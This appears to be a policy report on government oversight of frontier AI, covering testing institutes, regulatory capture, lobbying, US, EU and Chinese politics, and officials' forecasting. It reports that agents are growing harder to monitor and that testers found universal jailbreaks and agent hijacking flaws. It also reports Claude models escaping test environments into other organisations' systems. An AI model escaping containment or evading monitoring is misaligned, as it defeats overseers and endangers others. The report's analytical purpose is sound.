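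Both could be true. CAISSI had stopped publishing before the transfer plan became public, so the transfer cannot explain why it stopped. But Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months before October, so White House involvement may have begun before the publishing stopped. If CAISSI starts publishing again, including results that embarrass a company or the administration, the critics' case will look weaker.

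Britain's recent experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still speak publicly. In September 2026, Jade Leung became vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November, the institute's directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026) and published it. But this openness depends on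 custom and the current ministers. UK AISI is part of a ministry, and a government that disliked its findings could probably keep them private.

### Information asymmetry and capture

Information asymmetry would matter less if a regulator could treat a company's silence as bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this sometimes works. Suppose everyone knows that each seller has tested its product and can prove the result. The sellers with the best results publish them. Those with the next best results then publish too, so that buyers do not group them with sellers whose results are worse, and so on until only the worst are silent.

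In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that a seller's silence may not reveal a bad result if outsiders don't know whether the seller has a result at all. Suppose six of ten AI developers test whether their models can hack into a bank. Four get reassuring results and publish them, and two find a problem and say nothing. The other four never run the test. A regulator can't tell which two of the six silent companies found a problem.

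A law that requires every developer to run specified tests and report the results would stop developers from avoiding bad results by not testing, provided that the regulator can check the reports. A law that only requires developers to report bad results might make this problem worse, because a developer could comply by not running the tests.

A regulator that has the facts may still favour the company, a problem known as capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic explanation. A rule may cost one company hundreds of millions of dollars and bring each citizen only a small benefit, so the company has far more reason than any citizen to lobby the regulator. Later writers described a subtler kind of capture, in which officials learn the subject from the industry's engineers and gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable.

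AI testing bodies are exposed to both kinds. Few people outside the frontier developers have worked on the largest models, so governments recruit from the companies and lose staff to them. Governments also depend on the companies for access to models and sometimes for resources. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits may well help the lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and does not regulate either company. Still, ministers might hesitate to confront two companies that are giving the lab credits worth up to twice what the government is spending on it.

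A ban on hiring from industry would do harm too. If the press reports about Burns are right, the US government lost a director with frontier experience because of the company Burns had worked for.

OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may want a competent tester because users would then trust AI products more, or it may want a government body that can endorse its models but has no power to punish it. More money would help the public in the first case, but in the second it would help mainly if it came with new powers or published results.

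### What the Boeing 737 MAX adds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much of what AI testers lack, including the legal power to ground aircraft, detailed standards and decades of accident data. It still certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

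The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 of them. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know about this change when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group.

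A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA, an example of information asymmetry. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions at Boeing's urging, which looks more like capture.

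Part of this applies directly to AI. A developer can change a model, its safety filters or the tools connected to it after government testers have finished, just as Boeing strengthened MCAS after officials had formed their view of it. Regulators therefore can't infer much about a later version from a good test result unless the company has to report important changes. The AI Office's 36 evaluators also oversee companies with thousands of employees, so they will have to rely on much of what those employees tell them.

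AI is harder to oversee than aircraft in one respect. Boeing knew how its MCAS software worked, so an FAA engineer could have understood the danger quickly if the company had explained it. AI developers often don't understand their own models that well, so even an honest company's account may be incomplete.

The comparison can also make AI testing look worse than it is, because UK AISI's staff run their own tests, while the FAA relied heavily on people Boeing paid. Delegation did not always lead to disaster, either. The FAA relied on manufacturers' staff throughout the period from February 2009 to April 2018, when no passenger died in an accident on a US passenger airline. But aviation had other protections, such as trained pilots, compulsory accident investigations and many years of experience with similar aircraft. Frontier AI has few equivalents, so it is riskier for its regulators to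 rely on the companies.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Developers increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. To catch misbehavior, a company often has a second model read an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that such checks can catch it doing something undesirable.

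*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits to assess how oversight might change. The UK AISI team warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. The institute then tracked the properties that oversight depends on when it tested models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

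This raises the level of skill a regulator needs. An official with modest training can notice a plan to break a rule in an agent's written reasoning, but finding out whether that reasoning reflects what the model is really doing is a research problem, and a government needs researchers to work on it. The change also affects several sources of information at once, because company reports, outside audits and accident investigations all rely on records of what a model did and why. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not sacrifice scrutiny for capability.

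The finding supports the case for UK AISI's own budget, which is a reason for other groups to check it. But the institute had access to the models before release, which few outsiders get. Without a public body with that access, the main evidence would come from the companies whose products are becoming harder to monitor.

### What testing has changed in released models

Testing bodies have the clearest record on safeguards, the protections meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. UK AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got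 round the safeguards of every system they tested.

UK AISI worked with the companies on these protections, but it's unclear how much of the improvement was due to its work, because the companies also had their own safety teams and reasons to avoid a scandal. A fairer test would compare safeguards the institute had attacked with similar ones it had not.

Individual fixes are better evidence of what government testers can find. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISSI, then called CAISI, had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known weakness could take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around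 its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which led the company to rebuild part of its safeguards instead of fixing flaws one at a time. Both companies had an interest in showing that they cooperate with governments, but they described specific weaknesses and how they responded. The US centre did its share on a small budget, so even a tiny testing body can make a released product safer when a company wants its help. The companies repaired the security and filters around their models, and neither reported that government testing had led it to make an underlying model less capable or cancel a release.

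## How do politics and institutional design shape what governments decide?

UK AISI and CAISI can't order a developer to do anything, because no legislature has given them that power. Whether one does so depends on who lobbies it, how many people can block a bill, whether lawmakers trust whoever will run the agency after the next election, and what has recently gone wrong. Political scientists had theories about all these influences long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

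### Money from AI companies

Stigler's point that a company has far more reason to lobby than any one citizen applies to legislatures as well as regulators. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the citizens' greater numbers don't make up for this. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $200 million each and spare 300 million people $10 of harm each. The rule would bring $3 billion of benefits for $1 billion of costs. But each developer could sensibly spend $50 million to stop it, while hardly anybody would give up an afternoon to defend $10, especially since they would get the $10 anyway if others did the work.

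Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The donors disagree about regulation, however. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Under Olson's theory, we wouldn't expect a company to fund the public's side of the argument.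 Anthropic may believe in the rules, and it may also expect them to cost its competitors more than Anthropic.

The two sides' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money did little to produce a friendlier member of Congress. In the general election, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most on among those in competitive races lost the race for a South Carolina Senate seat to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night.

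Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers a reason for these failures, arguing that companies get their way most easily on technical questions that voters ignore. AI is no longer one of those questions, and the super PACs seem to have noticed. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated days before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of the rest of the autumn money went to candidates who were going to win anyway.

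Giving money to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may get the donor a meeting afterwards. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described the visitors as donors. The attack on Bores may also discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, which election results wouldn't show. So the industry's losses in November are good evidence that its money is a poor way to decide who gets elected to Congress, but much weaker evidence about how the money affects what members do in office.

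### Who can block a federal law

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart.

For example, suppose AI laws are rated from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban on the most advanced systems), and current law is at 2. Three veto players would ideally like 1, 5 and 8, and each accepts a change only if it brings the law closer to that ideal. Two of them want stricter rules, but the player at 1 refuses anything above 2, so the law stays where it is. If some event moves that player's ideal from 1 to 4, all three will accept anything between 2 and 6. They still won't agree on 8, because the player now at 4 would rather keep the current law.

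In the United States, a bill can be blocked at many points. It normally needs a committee chair willing to take it up, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to skip most of the Senate's steps by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

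Cruz said that any federal standard must also deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws. Whether federal law should override these laws is a long-running dispute in American AI policy. Supporters of an override argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the country in its race with China. Opponents reply that an override without a strong federal law would leave no rules, and that states can act while Congress is still debating.

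The veto players that stop Congress from regulating frontier AI also protect the few binding rules that exist. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order alone can't repeal a state law. California's law of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Most newer state laws have narrower targets, such as chatbots and automated decisions, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

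A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, would be much harder to pass than Warner's board. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Supporters say nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so building one first and regulating it later may not work. Critics worry that a ban would give up large benefits, that rival countries would ignore it, and that officials could not tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. A ban is a 10 on the made-up scale. Even if an event persuaded the most reluctant player to accept moderate rules, that player would still prefer the current law to a ban.

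### Designing an agency that opponents may one day run

Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) argues that American agencies are often ineffective because politicians design them that way. Opponents of a new agency who can't stop it will bargain for procedures that slow it down. Its supporters also have a reason to limit its discretion, because they will lose an election sooner or later and don't want the winners to redirect it. Moe's examples include the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. The law required the commission to invite outside groups to draft its safety standards, and it issued few standards before Congress dropped the requirement in 1981.

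Cruz also objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". An opponent who hoped to cripple the board might ask for this, since a developer's lawyers could keep an order in court until the model was out of date. But the worry is also reasonable, because Commerce had forced Anthropic to take two models off the market that June, and senators of either party might hesitate to give more power to a department whose head answers to a president they distrust. Offering Cruz a compromise could help show which motive he has. The board could issue an emergency order at once, and a judge would have to review it within, say, ten days. Somebody who mainly feared abuse would have much less reason to refuse.

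Presidents can avoid this bargaining by acting alone, but their successors can then reverse their actions the same way. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which among other things required developers to hand over their safety test results, on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). A law would probably have survived, though Congress might never have passed one. CAISI is unstable partly because the Biden administration also set up its predecessor without an act of Congress.

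### From misbehaving agents to a voluntary pact

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that new policy becomes possible when a recognised problem, a worked-out solution and a favourable political mood coincide. A focusing event makes people recognise a problem suddenly. People in AI safety often hope for a "warning shot", an AI incident alarming enough to change minds but small enough to recover from.

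In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Congress responded quickly at first. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later they were arguing over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the window for passing anything before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The talks had stopped by the end of the month.

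One of Kingdon's ingredients, a prepared solution, was partly missing. A House task force had published principles and proposals for AI legislation, but Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made them "obsolete", Duball reports. AI changes fast enough to make a prepared solution outdated before an event builds support for it.

The White House acted instead. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

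- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix problems

These measures are sensible and would make a company that took them seriously safer. But although Trump called the accord "morally binding", it creates no legal duty, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a company that ignored a bad audit would answer mostly to its own directors. Asked who would deal with harmful uses of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that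 deceive consumers. The commission might treat a broken safety promise as deception, but it would have to convince a court.

Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It will coordinate federal AI policy and talk to industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Trump said its aim was to keep America in the lead. A presidential task force has no power over companies beyond what its members' departments already have.

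| Step | What it legally requires of developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order reported in June 2026, which sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Nothing, since companies choose whether to take part | The Treasury and two security agencies run the clearinghouse |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | Company boards and the auditors they use |
| Order on the term "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable, as it covers only agencies' wording |
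| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Nothing | The Force reports to the president |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill (not passed) | Access to models 45 days before release, safety plans, incident reports | The board |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Published safety plans, reports of critical incidents | A state emergency office receives the reports, and the attorney general can seek fines |

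So a run of alarming events changed what the government said and how it organised itself, but added no federal duty for developers. The accord could still lead to one. It says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and its written list of four layers gives Congress something to copy. It could also make legislation less likely, if members who feel some pressure to act can point to the accord as evidence that somebody already has. Roll Call reports that Johnson did roughly this outside the White House, where he praised the industry's statement of principles and committed to no legislation.

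### Why Europe wants to delay its own rules

Unlike Congress, the European Union had overcome political opposition to regulating AI, and its AI Act was already law, with fixed dates. In July 2025, more than forty chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed delays to the Act in its Digital Omnibus.

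Its official reason was that the technical standards were late. A hospital supplier that guessed in 2026 what "appropriate accuracy" meant might have to redo the work in 2027. Supporters also pointed to Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission, which blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weak growth in technology.

More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the wider package. Critics argue that someone an algorithm rejects for a job in 2027 needs as much protection as someone rejected in 2028. A delay also favours companies that waited over those that prepared on time, and it sets a precedent that lobbyists can cite when they seek a second delay.

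The late standards were a real problem, but the Commission had options other than delay. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it write common specifications when standards are missing. It could also have kept the original date and told national authorities to be lenient with companies that had made an honest attempt to comply. The delay fits a wider shift from safety towards "competitiveness", which the London think tank Chatham House describes as a response to industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. Chatham House adds that the digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the delay, because governments worried about slow growth might have wanted it anyway.

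### What China's system does faster, and what it hides

China has far fewer veto players. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and seven agencies issued the final version in July. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. Chinese regulators can also act quickly against a single company. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app less than a week after Didi listed in New York.

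Chinese ministries bargain with one another and listen to companies. The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI rules required providers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The July version required only effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted models that a company doesn't offer to the public. The rules mostly govern what a chatbot may tell people, so they might not cover an AI agent that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

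China's political system handles bad news poorly. After officials concealed cases during the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built a computer network that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. But in late 2019, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who preferred to control the reports, Steven Lee Myers reported in *The New York Times* in 2020. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. The national government had the technology and authority it needed, but local officials could protect their careers by withholding bad news.

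The same thing could happen with AI. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give network operators only hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, far less than the 72 hours in Warner's bill. But a city government that has invested in an AI company, and has told Beijing that the investment is going well, has a strong reason to call an incident minor. Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) finds that Chinese regulators are lax with technology companies for years, partly because warnings travel slowly up the hierarchy, and then crack down too hard when the leadership takes an interest.

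Americans also hide bad news, as CAISSI's silence since the summer suggests, but they have more trouble keeping it hidden. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Of the six steps from a problem to a remedy, China is probably better placed than the United States to decide, find the legal authority and carry out an order, but worse placed to notice a problem or admit that a remedy has failed. China's system is better suited to dangers that are obvious to everyone, and the American system to dangers that a junior engineer notices first, provided that somebody in government can act on the warning.

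### Would a serious accident produce good policy?

Many people in AI policy expect governments to act properly only after something terrible happens. Chatham House argues that lasting international rules may emerge only from a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than cooperation. Some senators plan on the same assumption. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election.

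Drug safety is the most encouraging precedent. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a toxic solvent, killing more than a hundred people, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and that law is still the foundation of American drug regulation. A reform bill had been before Congress since 1933, so a solution was already available when the deaths created enough support to pass it. Afterwards, an agency had a permanent interest in defending the law.

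Even after a terrible event, a minority with the power to block legislation can prevent a response, as happened with gun control in the United States. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, a proposal to extend background checks won a majority in the Senate but failed because it got 54 votes and needed 60. Congress didn't pass a significant gun law until 2022, after another school massacre, and that law was narrower.

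Some reforms pass but are later weakened. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven workers in 2010, the Interior Department took six years to finish its main new rule on controlling wells. A new administration loosened the rule three years later. By then few voters were paying attention but oil companies still were, which is another example of Olson's problem.

A bad reform can also last. After a series of dog attacks, the British Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which banned four types of dog. The ban is still in force, but hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. Dogs of every legal breed can bite, and the ban did nothing about careless owners.

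The closest parallel to the White House accord is the American nuclear industry after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Within the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judges that it made the plants much safer. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them, which is roughly what AI developers now say about themselves. But the AI accord, though it has outside auditors, lacks the nuclear industry's shared inspectorate, common grades and powerful regulator. The institute sends in experienced inspectors and grades every plant, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. It is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. The commission did so in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where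 control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and the institute's warnings had not been enough.

Useful reform after an accident is probably rarer than these famous cases suggest, because people forget the accidents after which nothing changed. An accident seems to help most when a workable bill is ready, no determined opponent can block it, and some organisation stays focused on the subject after press coverage ends. Draft AI bills exist, but they go out of date quickly and many people can block them. A rushed response could also repeat the dog law's mistake by banning the model in the headlines and leaving equally dangerous ones on sale.

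## How well do officials judge evidence and uncertain risks?

Even when politics leaves officials free to act on AI, they have to judge what is true and what would work. A single decision is weak evidence of how well they do this. If a general gives an attack a 70% chance of success and it fails, the general may have been wrong or just unlucky. Over a hundred such predictions, luck mostly cancels out, and about seventy of the attacks should succeed if the general's estimates are accurate. Researchers use this idea to measure one part of decision quality, which is whether officials' confidence matches how often they are right.

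### Too sure of themselves

The largest public test of this kind is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). At four defence colleges, 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates of how likely statements were to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

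The study graded each person with a Brier score, which counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = average of (estimate − truth)²

Lower scores are better. An official who gives a statement a 90% chance of being true scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, which averages about 0.35 when 57% of such statements are true. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.25, so most would have done better by answering 50% every time. The officials did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

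The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever claim they were asked about was true. Half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this type they added up to 110%.

The officials answered this survey quickly and with nothing at stake, and they may do better when they have time. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in their ordinary work and found them underconfident. Smaller American studies had mixed results. The survey is therefore better evidence about a minister's first reaction in an emergency than about a report an agency spent a month writing.

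Some of the officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the rest, which is a good improvement for so little reading but still worse than answering 50% to every question. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. This helped because a large share of the survey's statements were true, but it could make estimates of rare disasters less accurate. An engineer who puts a reactor's chance of a meltdown this year at 0.01% shouldn't raise it to 10% because other people are overconfident.

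### What forecasting tournaments found

Knowing a subject well does not make someone good at forecasting it. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most of the experts. Experts who combined many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

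Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about world politics. A small group of "superforecasters" did very well. The volunteers as a whole were overconfident, though less so than the NATO officials. Events the volunteers called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a training course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

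AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

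The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although its human forecasts dated from 2024 and it had to extrapolate from them. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing sides. A year earlier the forecaster had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both. (De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

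A ministry could use such a system to get a good probability within minutes, but mainly for the sort of question used in forecasting tournaments. One Metaculus question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Many similar quarters had come before, and the answer arrived within months. If a minister asks whether AI agents will escape human control in the next ten years, a forecaster may still give a sensible answer, but there are no similar past cases to check it against.

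### How new evidence changes beliefs

Officials also have to revise their opinions when evidence arrives. A simple formula describes how far somebody moves:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's result − old estimate)

If *k* is 0 the person ignores the study, and if it is 1 the person adopts its result completely. The right value depends on how uncertain the old estimate and the study are, with uncertainty measured as variance (the square of the standard deviation):

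*k* = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study)

Suppose an official expects a school-meals programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If the official's estimate and the study's are equally uncertain, the weight on the study's finding, *k*, is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If the study was small and its estimate has three times the variance of the official's, *k* is 0.25 and the new estimate should be 2.5.

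Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people with this ideal. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the others were researchers or aid agency staff. Each person predicted the effect of a hypothetical programme, saw invented study results that were randomly better or worse than predicted, and then predicted the effect again.

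People responded more to good news than to bad news in two of the three main tests. The evidence that they paid too little attention to a study's margin of error was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of three tests. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the formula would justify. The policymakers were not noticeably more biased than the researchers, but the study included so few policymakers that it could have missed a modest difference. The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

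The optimism about good news may not be general. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found little sign of it among 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, who read about real studies of early-childhood programmes. The officials valued research enough to give up, on average, the equivalent of about $36 for a study's result, from a budget the experimenters had given them. They trusted large studies more than small ones, though probably not by as much as they should have. About a quarter did not change their estimate.

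According to Nakajima (2021), American education officials also prefer large studies and studies from places like their own, but they don't prefer experiments to observational studies. Suppose an AI developer reports that customers who switched on an optional safety filter had half as many incidents as those who didn't. The filter may work, or careful customers may have been more likely to switch it on. An official who gives this report as much weight as a controlled experiment could require a filter that does nothing.

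### Why cities ignore their own successful trials

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether showing officials research changes policy. At a convention for Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. One to two years later, attending had raised municipalities' use of such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Only 38% of those invited attended, so the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points.

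That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and no lobby opposes them. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in which 30 US cities had worked with behavioural scientists to improve a letter or email, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. Even under these conditions, the cities went on to use the new version in only 27% of cases.

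| Feature of the trial | Adopted if yes | Adopted if no |
|---|---|---|
| The city already sent a similar letter or email | 67% | 12% |
| The effect was in the top third (compared with the bottom third) | 38% | 17% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial was still there | 33% | 19% |
| The city was one of the larger ones | 32% | 22% |

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had seemed to do harm. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent, because somebody only had to change the wording. If the trial had created a new letter, somebody had to find the staff and set up a process for sending it again, and usually nobody did. Academics and behavioural scientists had expected a gap of 11 percentage points between existing and new letters, but it was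 55. The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from using every version that worked.

DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help. The employees ranked priority from their leaders above money, staff and training, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders least helpful. An AI safety measure would therefore probably spread faster as an extra clause in a standard purchasing contract than as a new monthly report, even if the report were the better idea.

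### What organisations add

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), the classic account of how organisations shape decisions, uses three models to explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The rational-actor model treats a government as one person who weighs options and picks the best. The organisational model treats a government's actions as the output of large bodies following standard routines. The governmental-politics model treats decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests.

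The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy and then built the launch sites without camouflage, which let American spy planes recognise them. The combination makes no sense as one person's plan. Allison attributes it to construction crews building the sites as they always had at home, where they had no need to hide them.

American officials decided on 4 October 1962 to photograph western Cuba, but the flight that discovered the Soviet missiles didn't take place until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about whose pilot should fly it.

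The information that reached President Kennedy had also been filtered. When he asked about a small air strike on the missiles alone, the Air Force offered a plan for hundreds of sorties and would not promise to destroy every missile. A manual listed the missiles as mobile, and planners took this to mean that the Soviets might move them before the attack. Civilian specialists who looked more closely the following week thought a small strike could well succeed, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade.

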